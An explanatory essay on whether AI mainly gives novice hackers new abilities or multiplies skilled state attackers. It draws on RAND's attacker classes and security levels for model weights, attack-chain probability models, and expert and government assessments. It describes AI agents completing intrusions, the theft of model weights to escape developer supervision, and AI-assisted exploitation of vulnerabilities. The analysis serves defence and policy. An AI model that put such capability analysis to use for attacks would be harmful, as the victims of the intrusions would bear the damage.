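# Whether AI makes weak cyber attackers capable or mainly multiplies strong ones

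## What are the two readings, and how are attackers and security levels ranked?

People who break into computer systems can now use a language model to write and correct code. They can also hand large parts of an intrusion to an AI agent, which is a model connected to tools that carries out a multi-step task with little human direction. The dispute is mostly about whether AI makes weak attackers capable or mainly lets already capable attackers do more. The answer matters for crime and espionage, and also for how well AI companies must guard their own models, since the usual scheme for guarding them ranks defences by the kind of attacker each should stop.

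Two invented cases show the difference. In the first, a man with no security training spends a weekend with an AI agent, breaks into the network of a mid-sized company and copies its customer records. A year earlier he would have failed. In the second, a state hacking team of a few dozen professionals, who could always get into companies like that one, starts using the same agent. The agent gives the team no new abilities, but lets it run ten operations in the time that one used to take.

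*Uplift* is the difference that AI makes to what an attacker achieves, compared with the same attacker without it. It can be measured in relative or absolute terms, and the choice can change who appears to benefit most. Suppose (the numbers are made up) that AI takes a novice from 1 success in 100 attempts to 10, and a professional from 50 to 75. The novice gained more in relative terms, with 10 times as many successes against the professional's 1.5 times, but the professional gained more in absolute terms, 25 percentage points against 9. Controlled trials often report the absolute difference. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, for instance, novices with AI completed the easiest of three full attacks 18 percentage points more often than novices without it, against 5 points for the participants the researchers compared them with. Most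 of that study's estimates were not statistically significant, so these figures are more useful as an illustration of the measure than as evidence of who gains more.

Uplift also differs by what improves. An attack may become more likely to succeed (efficacy uplift), the attacker may launch more attacks (volume uplift), or he may become able to go after larger or better defended victims (target uplift). The man with the free weekend gained efficacy uplift and perhaps target uplift, while the state team gained volume uplift.

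The *ceiling reading* is the view that AI mainly gives weak attackers capabilities they lacked. The *multiplier reading* is the view that it mainly gives already capable attackers more speed and scale. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has come close to stating the ceiling reading outright. CyberScoop, a trade news outlet, summarised Anthropic's threat report on misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 as finding that AI had removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers over lone criminals. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports more narrowly that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, completed complex offensive tasks on prompts that contained no real security knowledge, including some that novices and fairly technical people had failed to complete with the chatbots of 2025. A sceptical article in Lawfare, by contrast, argues that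 no state-sponsored group has yet used AI to produce a result that was previously impossible. That only partly supports the multiplier reading, because a lack of new abilities among states is not evidence that they have become faster.

The two readings do not exclude each other, because the same tool can make a novice capable and speed up a state team. They disagree about which effect is larger. The two invented cases also don't cover every outcome. A strong team may gain an ability it never had, and a weak criminal may learn nothing and simply send more of the same fraudulent emails. Comparing only novices and elite states also leaves out the attackers in between. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* argues that moderately resourced groups, such as the Akira ransomware gang, benefit most, because less skilled operators often cannot tell when a model's output is wrong.

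### The steps of an attack

An intrusion takes several steps. The attacker picks a target and researches its staff and machines. He gets a first foothold, perhaps with a stolen password, by tricking an employee, or through a software flaw. The foothold usually gives him limited access (to an ordinary employee's laptop, say), so he has to gain more privileges on it, move from there to other machines, and find the one that holds what he came for. Then he has to copy or destroy the data before anybody stops him. Lockheed Martin, the defence company, calls this sequence the cyber kill chain; a plainer name is "attack chain".

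An attack succeeds only if every step succeeds. If an attack has six independent steps and the attacker has a 50% chance at each, he completes it about 1.6% of the time. At 90% per step, he completes it about 53% of the time. A tool that makes him excellent at five steps but leaves him unable to do the last gives him nothing he can sell. Evidence that AI helps with one step is therefore weak evidence that it produces more completed intrusions.

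*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research nonprofit RAND, contains the most thorough public catalogue of the links. It lists 38 methods in nine categories, and many of the methods involve no hacking, such as bribery, planted job candidates and armed break-ins. Real campaigns typically combine several methods, according to RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The experts in that report also judged that some methods work for attackers at every level of ability because they depend on the defender's mistakes, such as exposed passwords or wrongly configured systems. A novice may therefore not need AI to attack a careless victim.

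Much of the argument about AI depends on software flaws. A known vulnerability has a fix, so an attacker who exploits one is betting that the victim has not installed it, and is often right. One case in RAND (2024) is SamSam, a program that criminals used for extortion. From 2015 to 2018 its operators were still exploiting flaws from 2010 to 2012, and by 2018 they had reportedly earned $5.9 million. The breach of LastPass, which makes a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix had come out. Off-the-shelf toolkits let people with very little expertise probe systems for such flaws, and did so before language models could write usable code.

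A zero-day is a flaw that has no fix and is probably unknown to the software's maker, who has had zero days to deal with it. Zero-days are hard to find, and the ones in widely used software are the most valuable. They are also perishable, because each use risks exposing the flaw to defenders. Large organisations such as state agencies invest in finding them and then reuse them across operations, so that for those agencies the extra cost of one more attack can be very low. (In between lie flaws that somebody has reported but that the maker has not fully fixed.)

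### Model weights, and why anyone would steal them

Training an AI model produces a very large set of learned numbers, its weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The weights of a frontier model, one at or beyond the best of its time, fill terabytes and hold the results of nearly all the data, computing time and research that the developer paid for. Nevo and colleagues cite reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs but still needs computers to run the model. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues estimated that running it costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure it had before training, which is a far smaller secret than the weights and might be inferred from them.

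One motive for stealing a model is to save money, and another is to escape supervision. The company that built a model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but none of this constrains someone running their own copy. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* adds that stolen weights can lead to targeted attacks. A model that is good at hacking is therefore itself worth stealing, since the thief gets all of its uplift and none of its restrictions. Nevo and colleagues count at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Theft is a concern only for models that companies keep closed, because guarding copies of published weights is pointless.

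### RAND's five classes and five levels

Nevo and colleagues drew on interviews with 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies. They sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind them. They also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is the protection a system needs against the attack class with the same number.

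| Class | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access | Typical operations | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None beforehand | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers attacking at random | SL1: likely thwarts these attempts |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own attack infrastructure; no prior access | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority or untargeted attacks | SL2: likely thwarts most of these |
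| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure and no prior access; insiders have fewer resources but sensitive access | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely thwarts these |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in several professions | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4: likely thwarts most of these |
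| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states prioritise most | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of these |

The classes describe operations, not organisations, so a careless, untargeted attack by a formidable group counts as OC2. OC3 is unusual because it covers both an attack by ten skilled outsiders and one by a single disgruntled employee. Nevo and colleagues group them because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment.

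The levels are cumulative, and they get expensive. SL2 mostly means applying good practice everywhere. At SL3 a company must assume the attacker has unexpected access or abilities, and it needs two independent layers of security. SL4 calls for four layers and SL5 for eight, along with keeping the weights, except in production use, on a network with no outside connection. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues judged SL5 unachievable for the time being. Their experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against everybody, and others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

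They also had the experts estimate how likely one operation of each class was to succeed with each method. The assumed victim is an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection, and "success" means getting closer to the weights, not walking off with them. The estimates for software flaws:

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaw with a fix available | 40–60% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
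| Reported flaw, not fully fixed | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% |

Amateurs were already fairly good at exploiting known flaws in 2024, so AI has less to add there. The gap between an amateur and a crime syndicate was very large for single zero-days, so if the ceiling reading is right, this is one of the places where it should show.

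### Why the levels depend on who is in which class

These estimates fed directly into the levels. As a starting rule, a defence against some method belongs to the lowest level whose class has a better than 20% chance of using that method successfully. Defences against single zero-days therefore start at SL2. Now suppose that an AI agent took amateurs past 20%. By the same rule those defences would belong in SL1, and a company that had built SL1 to the old list would have a system that no longer did what the label promised. (Nevo and colleagues did not apply the rule mechanically; they adjusted the lists with their experts over several rounds. They also warn that the estimates describe feasibility at the time and could change substantially.)

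If AI mainly multiplies strong attackers, it raises the risk even if no attacker changes class. "Likely thwart" describes a single operation. A system that stops a given kind of attack 95% of the time will let through at least one of ten independent attempts about 40% of the time. RAND estimated in 2024 that the top cyber nations could each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers only a "handful" of operations, because each one takes up a thousand people with rare skills for years. If AI does part of their work, that number could grow, and a company that was once too low a priority for such an operation might become a target.

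RAND defines an OC3 operation as one "roughly less capable than or comparable to" ten experienced professionals working for several months. Read literally, this means that a lone amateur whose AI agent performs as well as those ten people is running an OC3 operation, whatever he spent. Whether any agent yet performs that well is an empirical question. The scale also assumes that each class has every capacity of the classes below it, but an agent that finds software flaws does not provide an insider, a wiretap or legal cover. Most of the methods that the experts rated lowest for all three weaker classes involve people, buildings or hardware. An amateur with a very good agent could be OC4 at writing attack code and OC1 at everything else, which a single scale can't represent.

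These classes matter because AI companies' voluntary safety policies often state which kinds of attacker a model must be secure against, and Nevo and colleagues designed the levels to fit such policies. Nevo has since written, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, that the threat ranges from sophisticated state hackers to less-resourced adversaries whom AI models will increasingly empower. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues nevertheless reprinted the class definitions in 2026 with the same head counts and budgets. Neither version specifies whether the ten professionals, or the hundred, have AI agents. An amateur with a good agent may one day match ten professionals who have none, but matching ten who use the same agent is much harder.

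## How can the same tool help weak and strong attackers in different ways?

The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of getting through each step given success at the earlier ones, even when the steps are not independent. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) calculate the success of whole attacks this way in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study led by SaferAI that covers attackers from amateurs to elite state teams.

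The next table gives invented figures for a weak attacker in three situations: without AI, with an AI that helps at every step except the fourth, and with an AI that helps at every step.

| Step | Without AI | AI helps with all but the fourth step | AI helps with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find a suitable victim | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2. Get a foothold | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3. Gain more privileges | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
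| 4. Reach the machine with the data | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 5. Copy the data out unnoticed | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Whole attack | 0.27% | 5.5% | 38% |

Without AI, the man needs about 370 attempts per success, so in practice he never succeeds. AI help with four of the five steps makes him 20 times more likely to succeed, but he still fails 17 times in 18. As long as he has only a 10% chance of completing the fourth step, his overall chance can't exceed 10%, even if he does everything else perfectly. Once his chance at the fourth step rises to 70%, he succeeds more than one time in three.

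The improvement at the fourth step multiplies the novice's overall chance by seven whenever it comes, but the gain in percentage points depends heavily on timing. If AI had improved only the fourth step, his chance would have risen from 0.27% to 1.9%, a gain nobody would notice. Coming after the other four improvements, the same change adds 33 points. So AI can get steadily better at hacking for years with little effect on completed attacks by novices, and then one more modest advance can have a very large effect.

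Real attacks are less rigid than this, because there are often several ways through a step. If an attacker can try two independent routes with chances A and B, his chance of getting through is A + B − AB. A second 10% route at the fourth step would raise that step to 19% and nearly double his overall chance of success. He can also buy stolen passwords or ready-made access to company networks on criminal markets, and Murray and colleagues model a small-time seller of such access in one of their scenarios. A weak attacker with some money could therefore skip some of the hard technical steps even before AI could do them, which makes AI's contribution smaller than the table suggests. AI's help would probably matter most at the steps that are hard to buy.

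### Success, volume and harm

A professional team that already succeeds 38% of the time can increase its success rate at most 2.6 times, because a perfect tool would bring it to 100%. A very good tool that raised the success rate on each of five equally hard steps from about 83% to 95% would double it. Any gain beyond 2.6 times has to come from running more operations. If the team has 10,000 working hours a year and an operation takes 1,000 of them, it can run ten operations. If AI cuts the work to 200 hours per operation, the team can run fifty.

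Whether this team or the novice comes out ahead depends on the measure. The table assumes, again with invented numbers, that the novice makes ten attempts a year against small victims who lose $50,000 each, and that the team's victims lose $1 million each.

| Measure | Weak attacker, all five steps improved | Strong team, five times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attack | 0.27% to 38% | 38% throughout |
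| Relative uplift in success | 142 times | none |
| Absolute uplift in success | 38 points | none |
| Attacks a year | 10 throughout | 10 to 50 |
| Successful attacks a year | 0.03 to 3.8 | 3.8 to 19 |
| Added damage a year | about $190,000 | about $15 million |

By either measure of success per attack, only the novice improves, but the tool adds 80 times as much damage when the team uses it as when the novice does. People who argue about who gains more without naming a measure can therefore both be right.

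Damage also depends on how many attackers there are. When there are more than about 80 such novices for every such team, the novices cause more of the added harm. If the fourth step stays at 10%, that threshold is nearly 600. Nobody has good figures for the size of either group, and Murray and colleagues say that public data on attackers' numbers and failed attempts is scarce.

Relative uplift is misleading when an attacker starts with almost no chance of success. If he had no chance without AI, any chance with it is an infinite improvement, and if he had one chance in a million, a hundredfold improvement still leaves him harmless. Absolute uplift avoids this problem but understates the gains of attackers who can choose from thousands of victims. A novice with a 5.5% success rate should expect to get into two or three companies if his agent can easily try fifty and he doesn't care which of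 them he robs. Repeated tries help much less against one particular well-defended company, since whatever stopped the first will probably stop the next.

Damage also differs from the attacker's reward. The 2017 WannaCry attack, which the United States attributed to North Korea, caused more than $4 billion in losses but earned about $250,000 in ransom. Average annual loss is also a poor measure for some targets. A single theft of model weights is irreversible, so a defender cares about the chance that anyone succeeds.

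### The cost of one more attack

The number of attacks depends in practice on what an attack costs and what it brings in, although the discussion so far has treated it as something an attacker decides in advance. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, assume that attackers don't launch an attack that costs more than its expected return. Many companies with poor security have therefore escaped attack because robbing them wasn't worth a skilled person's time.

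Suppose a criminal values his time at $50 an hour and has a one-in-five chance of breaking into a small company that would pay a $20,000 ransom. The attack is worth $4,000 to him on average. If it takes 200 hours, it costs him $10,000 of his time, and he leaves the company alone. If AI cuts it to 40 hours, it costs him $2,000, and he attacks, even though he has gained no new abilities.

Murphy and Stone expect AI to change cyber attacks in three ways. Attackers can hand over parts of the operation to an AI and supervise less. More people can attack, because an AI can coach someone who lacks the basic computer science that attacks used to require. Investigators will find it harder to identify attackers, because they rely on traces of habits, such as reused code and working hours, and an AI that writes new code around the clock leaves fewer of them. Needing less labour mostly helps people who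 could already do the work, coaching helps those who couldn't, and anonymity helps anyone who fears arrest.

Many companies lack basic protections. In a British government survey, 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks and 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. For a company without such protections, it makes little difference whether the extra attacks come from professionals turning to smaller targets or from newly capable amateurs. Because either group could cause it, a rise in attacks on small firms is, by itself, poor evidence for either the ceiling reading or the multiplier reading.

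This argument is about incentives, and Murphy and Stone do not measure any of it. They assume that AI keeps improving and that criminals can get models that will help them. Their most concrete evidence is that one of them exploited several serious known vulnerabilities within hours, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a 2024 model), the published descriptions of the vulnerabilities and the software's public change history. He was building a benchmark of such attacks at the time, so this is a case of AI making an expert faster.

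Murphy and Stone consider the objection that attackers already hold back on purpose, to avoid doing so much damage that a government has to respond. If so, cheaper attacks need not lead to many more of them. Their answer is that restraint is harder to coordinate among more attackers, and that attackers are bad at predicting the damage they will do. They point to the group behind the 2021 shutdown of the Colonial fuel pipeline in the United States, which said afterwards that it had not meant to cause such disruption. This answer seems right for amateurs but less obviously right for large groups, which have reputations to protect and sometimes a government to answer to.

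Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses*, written when capable agents were still a prospect, argues that something must be limiting the number of attacks, or it would already be higher. The limit could be a step that gets harder as more attackers do it, which the institute calls a rate-limiting step, or a reaction that grows with the number of attacks, such as police attention. AI would therefore raise the number significantly only if it helps with every rate-limiting step, no such reaction is close to setting in, and defenders don't gain as much from the same advance.

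These conditions often fail in the institute's examples. Attacks that flood a large network with junk traffic need many hijacked machines and a profitable victim without protection, and AI supplies neither. The institute expects personalised fraud against large numbers of people to grow, because the work is repetitive research and correspondence. Fraud against a few valuable people may not grow, because the supply of such targets is limited. This is a problem for the simple view that AI multiplies strong attackers. A state team that already attacks everyone it considers worth attacking gains little from being five times faster, unless the lower cost changes its view of who is worth attacking.

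### Which phases AI could make cheaper

How far AI can cut the cost of an operation depends on where the cost lies. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind study, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) asked ten offensive security experts at Google about thirteen famous attacks since 2010, including WannaCry, the Equifax breach and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. The experts estimated how many days of work and how much money a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each phase of an attack without AI. For seven of the thirteen attacks, two experts gave estimates and then reviewed each other's. The researchers converted the days into dollars and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

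| Phase | What the attacker does | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | Builds or adapts the malicious program | 9 of 13 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | Researches the target | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, encrypts or destroys | 5 | 18% (11% without SolarWinds) |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to run the program | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | Gets the program to the victim | 4 | 8% |
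| Command and control | Steers the hijacked machines from outside | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | Makes sure the program stays | 2 | 3% |

These shares put a limit on the multiplier. Suppose AI did all the weaponization and reconnaissance for free. That would remove 55% of the cost, and the same budget would pay for about 2.2 times as many operations. Even if it also did everything in the third-costliest phase, the figure would be about 3.7. A team that wants the fivefold increase of the earlier example has to shed 80% of its work, and so needs help nearly everywhere. (The shares are averages over very different attacks, so this is a rough guide. A team that reuses its tools pays for weaponization once and may have less to save there.)

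The figures show how many days each phase takes an expert. A novice couldn't complete some phases, such as building the program, however long he had. The same help with weaponization therefore saves the expert a third of his total time and removes a barrier for the novice. Rodriguez and colleagues call the first effect "throughput uplift" and the second "capability uplift". They argue that the main danger of advanced AI is that it reduces the resources needed for the stages that have so far limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups. On this view, that reduction supports the ceiling reading as readily as the multiplier reading.

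They then tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on the kinds of skill that the bottlenecks require, using 50 hacking puzzles that had never been public and allowing 30 commands per puzzle. The model solved 11: both trivial puzzles, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% at operational security (staying hidden and covering tracks), 30% at developing malware, 11% at gathering information and 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities. It typically failed because it made small syntax errors, which ruin a long sequence of commands, or fell back on generic strategies.

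Rodriguez and colleagues concluded from this that AI at the time would mainly increase attackers' "speed and scale" and would not give them breakthrough abilities. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025), in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, repeat the conclusion for a general audience and limit it to models "in isolation". This conclusion is often the first thing people cite for the multiplier reading, but the test supports only the part about breakthrough abilities. A model that fails most hard puzzles is unlikely to give an expert new powers. The test did not measure whether experts work faster with the model, so the claim about speed is an inference. The model also solved half of the easy puzzles, which the researchers describe as solvable by practitioners with limited experience, and that could help somebody with no experience a lot. Gemini 2.0 Flash is a small model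 from early 2025, and its most limiting failure, losing track of long tasks, is much less common in later agents.

Golden Gate Institute says the DeepMind analysis is far more rigorous than its own but leaves out the steps around the hacking, such as laundering the money. For criminals, one of these can be the step that stays at 10%.

### Nine attacks in numbers

Murray and colleagues tried to combine all of these pieces in one calculation of the yearly damage from one type of attack. They multiply four factors: the number of attackers, the attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage when it does. They estimate each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help and for attackers with AI, then compare the results. The chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step of the attack. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK,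 a standard catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 kinds.

Efficacy uplift is measured as the expected chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. Volume uplift is the total number of attacks (attackers times attacks per attacker) with AI divided by the total without it. Target uplift is assessed without a formula, by comparing attacks of the same kind on small and large victims.

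By this definition, volume uplift includes both new attackers joining in and experienced attackers doing more. The ceiling reading predicts more new attackers, and the multiplier reading predicts more activity from experienced ones, so a high volume uplift fits either reading unless the two groups are measured separately.

The nine scenarios each have an attacker from one of RAND's classes:

| Attacker | Attack | Estimated yearly damage with AI of late 2025 |
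|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Fraudulent emails that redirect a company's payments | Rises, the most of all nine |
| OC2 | Data theft with bought passwords, then extortion | Rises |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords by email and selling the access | Rises |
| OC3 | Flooding a bank or retailer with traffic | Rises |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a small or medium company | Rises |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a large company | Falls |
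| OC4 | Sabotage of a mid-sized power distributor | Rises |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a major power distributor | Rises |
| OC5 | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer | Falls |

For ransomware against a small company, the estimates with AI come from nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached. Each expert estimated how ten factors would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given benchmark task. They did this for five tasks of rising difficulty, so each gave 50 best guesses, with ranges. The nine then discussed their differences in a workshop and estimated again.

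Doing this for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so the researchers used simulated experts for the other eight. They prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

Monte Carlo sampling combines the estimates. The computer draws a random value from the range given for each factor, multiplies the values to get a yearly damage, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. All the values in a single draw come from the same expert, so each expert's optimism about the number of attackers stays paired with their optimism about success.

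In the one scenario where both groups gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were sometimes 70% lower. These gaps compound, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was in places more than ten times the simulated one. If the pattern holds elsewhere, the eight simulated scenarios understate AI's effect on volume and damage more than its effect on efficacy. That would bias the results somewhat against the view that AI mainly multiplies strong attackers, though one scenario is weak evidence of a pattern.

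AI of late 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and the increase did not depend consistently on the attacker's class. Expected damage rose most for amateur email fraud, which the simulated experts attributed to AI's ability to research people and write personalised messages. This is about as close as the study comes to supporting the ceiling reading, though amateurs were already committing this crime. Emails and stolen passwords also showed the largest volume uplift, in the OC1 fraud and OC2 data theft scenarios, but the chance of success per attack did not improve in the data theft scenario.

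The number of attacks per attacker was not the largest cause of change in any scenario. The simulated experts said that attacking more often attracts the police and that groups lack the infrastructure for it. Some human experts thought AI would remove the slow technical work and let a group attack far more often, but others doubted that groups would want the attention.

The results for target uplift are mixed. The number of ransomware groups attacking small companies rose, while the number attacking large ones barely rose. This fits Murphy and Stone's idea that cheaper attacks spread first to weakly defended firms. Among power companies, the number of attackers grew faster for large companies than for small ones once AI became very capable, but successful attacks grew faster against small companies.

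Murray and colleagues give two causes for the fall for OC5 espionage, which would mean, if taken literally, that AI makes the world's best hackers worse. First, the simulated experts reasoned that current tools would cause friction for such a team and might mislead it, though they conceded that the team could probably limit the damage. The second cause is an artefact of the method. The estimates for the world without AI had long tails of very high values, while the simulated experts tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges for the world with AI.

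A made-up example shows how this can produce a fall. For quantities, the researchers used a distribution whose average is the lowest value, plus four times the best guess, plus the highest value, all divided by six. Suppose an expert thinks that a group without AI makes 10 attacks a year, but perhaps as few as 5 or as many as 100. The average is then about 24. With AI, the expert's best guess rises to 12, with a range from 8 to 16, and the average is 12. The calculated number of attacks halves even though the expert believes that AI helps. The drop for ransomware against large companies has the same two causes, so neither fall is much of a reason to think that AI holds strong attackers back.

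The lack of a pattern by class is also weaker evidence than it seems. Each class in the study commits a different crime, so comparing amateurs with state teams also means comparing email fraud with espionage, and the study cannot show which class would gain more from using the same tool for the same attack. The researchers also included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a real difference, so seven increases out of nine are unsurprising. They left out combinations they considered unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. That makes sense for estimating today's damage, but the ceiling reading is about amateurs who suddenly become able to carry out such attacks. The researchers acknowledge that where an attack does not yet happen, the number of attackers starts at zero, so there is nothing to multiply.

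Several of the human experts said AI would not help with the hardest barrier to joining a ransomware gang, because it isn't technical. LockBit, a well-known gang, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and newcomers without a gang's name behind them have trouble convincing victims that they are a serious threat. Other experts replied that newcomers could work alone with old ransomware code that is freely available. The experts also disagreed about whether AI would help with negotiating the ransom, since being good at code doesn't make a model good at haggling. On the step of running malicious code, some thought AI would help the weaker OC3 groups and do little for the better ones, until it became good enough to help everybody. Others said a group had to be fairly skilled to count as OC3.

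The "AI of late 2025" in this calculation is also a conservative estimate of what existed. The researchers set its ability in October 2025 using two benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the tasks it attempted. On BountyBench, which uses real vulnerabilities, the best published result was 12.5%. Murray and colleagues note that nobody had yet added newer models to that scoreboard, so they probably underestimated what AI could do. Expected damage was significantly higher when they ran the calculation for an AI able to solve even the hardest of their chosen tasks. For the attack on the major power distributor, the simulated experts said current AI could not help much with sophisticated exploits, but an AI that mastered the benchmark probably could. This is similar to the fourth step of the earlier example. The calculation assumes that attackers have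 unrestricted access to the model and that defenders don't adapt. Murray and colleagues call the numbers illustrative and advise against basing decisions on them.

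## What did government assessments expect?

Governments had to judge who would gain from AI before there was much evidence. The most detailed public judgments come from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that advises the country on cyber attacks. Its analysts draw on classified intelligence as well as academic and industry work. In January 2024 the NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which covered the next two years. It published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025.

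In 2024 the analysts sorted attackers into three tiers and rated how much AI would help each tier with five tasks. The ratings, from lowest to highest, were "minimal", "moderate", "uplift" with no qualifier, and "significant".

| Task | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organised crime | Less skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
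| Researching the target (reconnaissance) | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Deceiving people and getting passwords (social engineering) | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Making malware and exploits (tools) | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Moving from the first machine to others (lateral movement) | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Copying out the data (exfiltration) | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

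The least skilled attackers gain the most in the first two rows, roughly as the ceiling reading predicts. AI removes the spelling and translation mistakes that often expose a fraudulent email, which helps attackers who already wrote convincing emails less. Two of the novices' entries include the phrase "from a low base". NCSC does not specify whether the grades measure relative or absolute uplift, but that phrase suggests relative uplift, which can be large for someone who remains a weak attacker.

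The analysts expected AI to give novices no help with lateral movement, the only task for which any tier gets none. A novice who improves at everything else gets into more accounts and then gets stuck, like the hypothetical attacker whose fourth step stayed at 10%. This fits the analysts' summary for novices, in which they expected more compromised devices and accounts but did not mention bigger thefts. They also thought novices' better access would likely add to ransomware worldwide. They didn't explain how, but a novice can sell his access to a gang that knows how to use it.

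The row for tools is harder to interpret because it seems to conflict with the text. There, the analysts judged it highly likely that only attackers who were already capable would benefit from AI's limited help with malware, exploits and lateral movement. In the table, novices gain more than organised criminals do. Perhaps the table counts simple malicious code, which organised criminals could already write, while the text is about harder work. The entry for the top states also combines how likely the gain is ("realistic possibility") with how large it is ("uplift").

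### What the probability words mean

British intelligence analysts share a scale that ties each such term to a range of percentages. The examples here come from the two assessments.

| Term | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% | Everybody has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish by 2027 |
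| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lag |
| Likely | 55–75% | Novices' improved access adds to the ransomware threat by early 2026 |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | AI improves the discovery and use of zero-days by skilled attackers up to 2027 |
| Almost certain | 95% or more | AI raises the volume and impact of attacks by early 2026 |

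On this scale, "a realistic possibility" means slightly less than even odds, which is lower than it sounds in ordinary English. "Unlikely" means a chance of about one in three or one in four. The analysts therefore thought the outcome in the top states' entry for tools was slightly less likely than not.

### Why the analysts expected states to keep the advanced uses

In 2024 NCSC judged it highly likely that the more sophisticated uses of AI would stay with attackers who had good training data, expertise in both AI and hacking, and money. Its reasoning was mostly about data. It thought AI could write malware that slips past security filters only if trained on good examples of attack code, and saw a realistic possibility that the most capable states had enough of them. It also considered data the main obstacle to automating reconnaissance and social engineering. Successful thefts would supply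 more data, which would favour attackers who were already stealing the most.

The analysts assumed no major breakthrough in AI for this forecast, and they saw a realistic possibility that expertise and money would matter less as better models spread.

In May 2025 they still expected that only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term. Most other groups would almost certainly use or adapt commercial and open models. They now expected AI to matter most in finding and exploiting software flaws, rather than in social engineering. AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities, which would increase attacks on systems whose owners hadn't installed the fixes. The gains in zero-days would go to skilled attackers who could adapt a model for the purpose or build their own.

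Later events have undermined the idea that an attacker needs his own model or his own data, such as a private collection of malware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that Google's Big Sleep agent helped to find a critical flaw in a widely used database engine. In a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. By April 2026, *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, treated finding flaws as something frontier models could already do, and warned that malicious actors could use the results at greater speed and scale.

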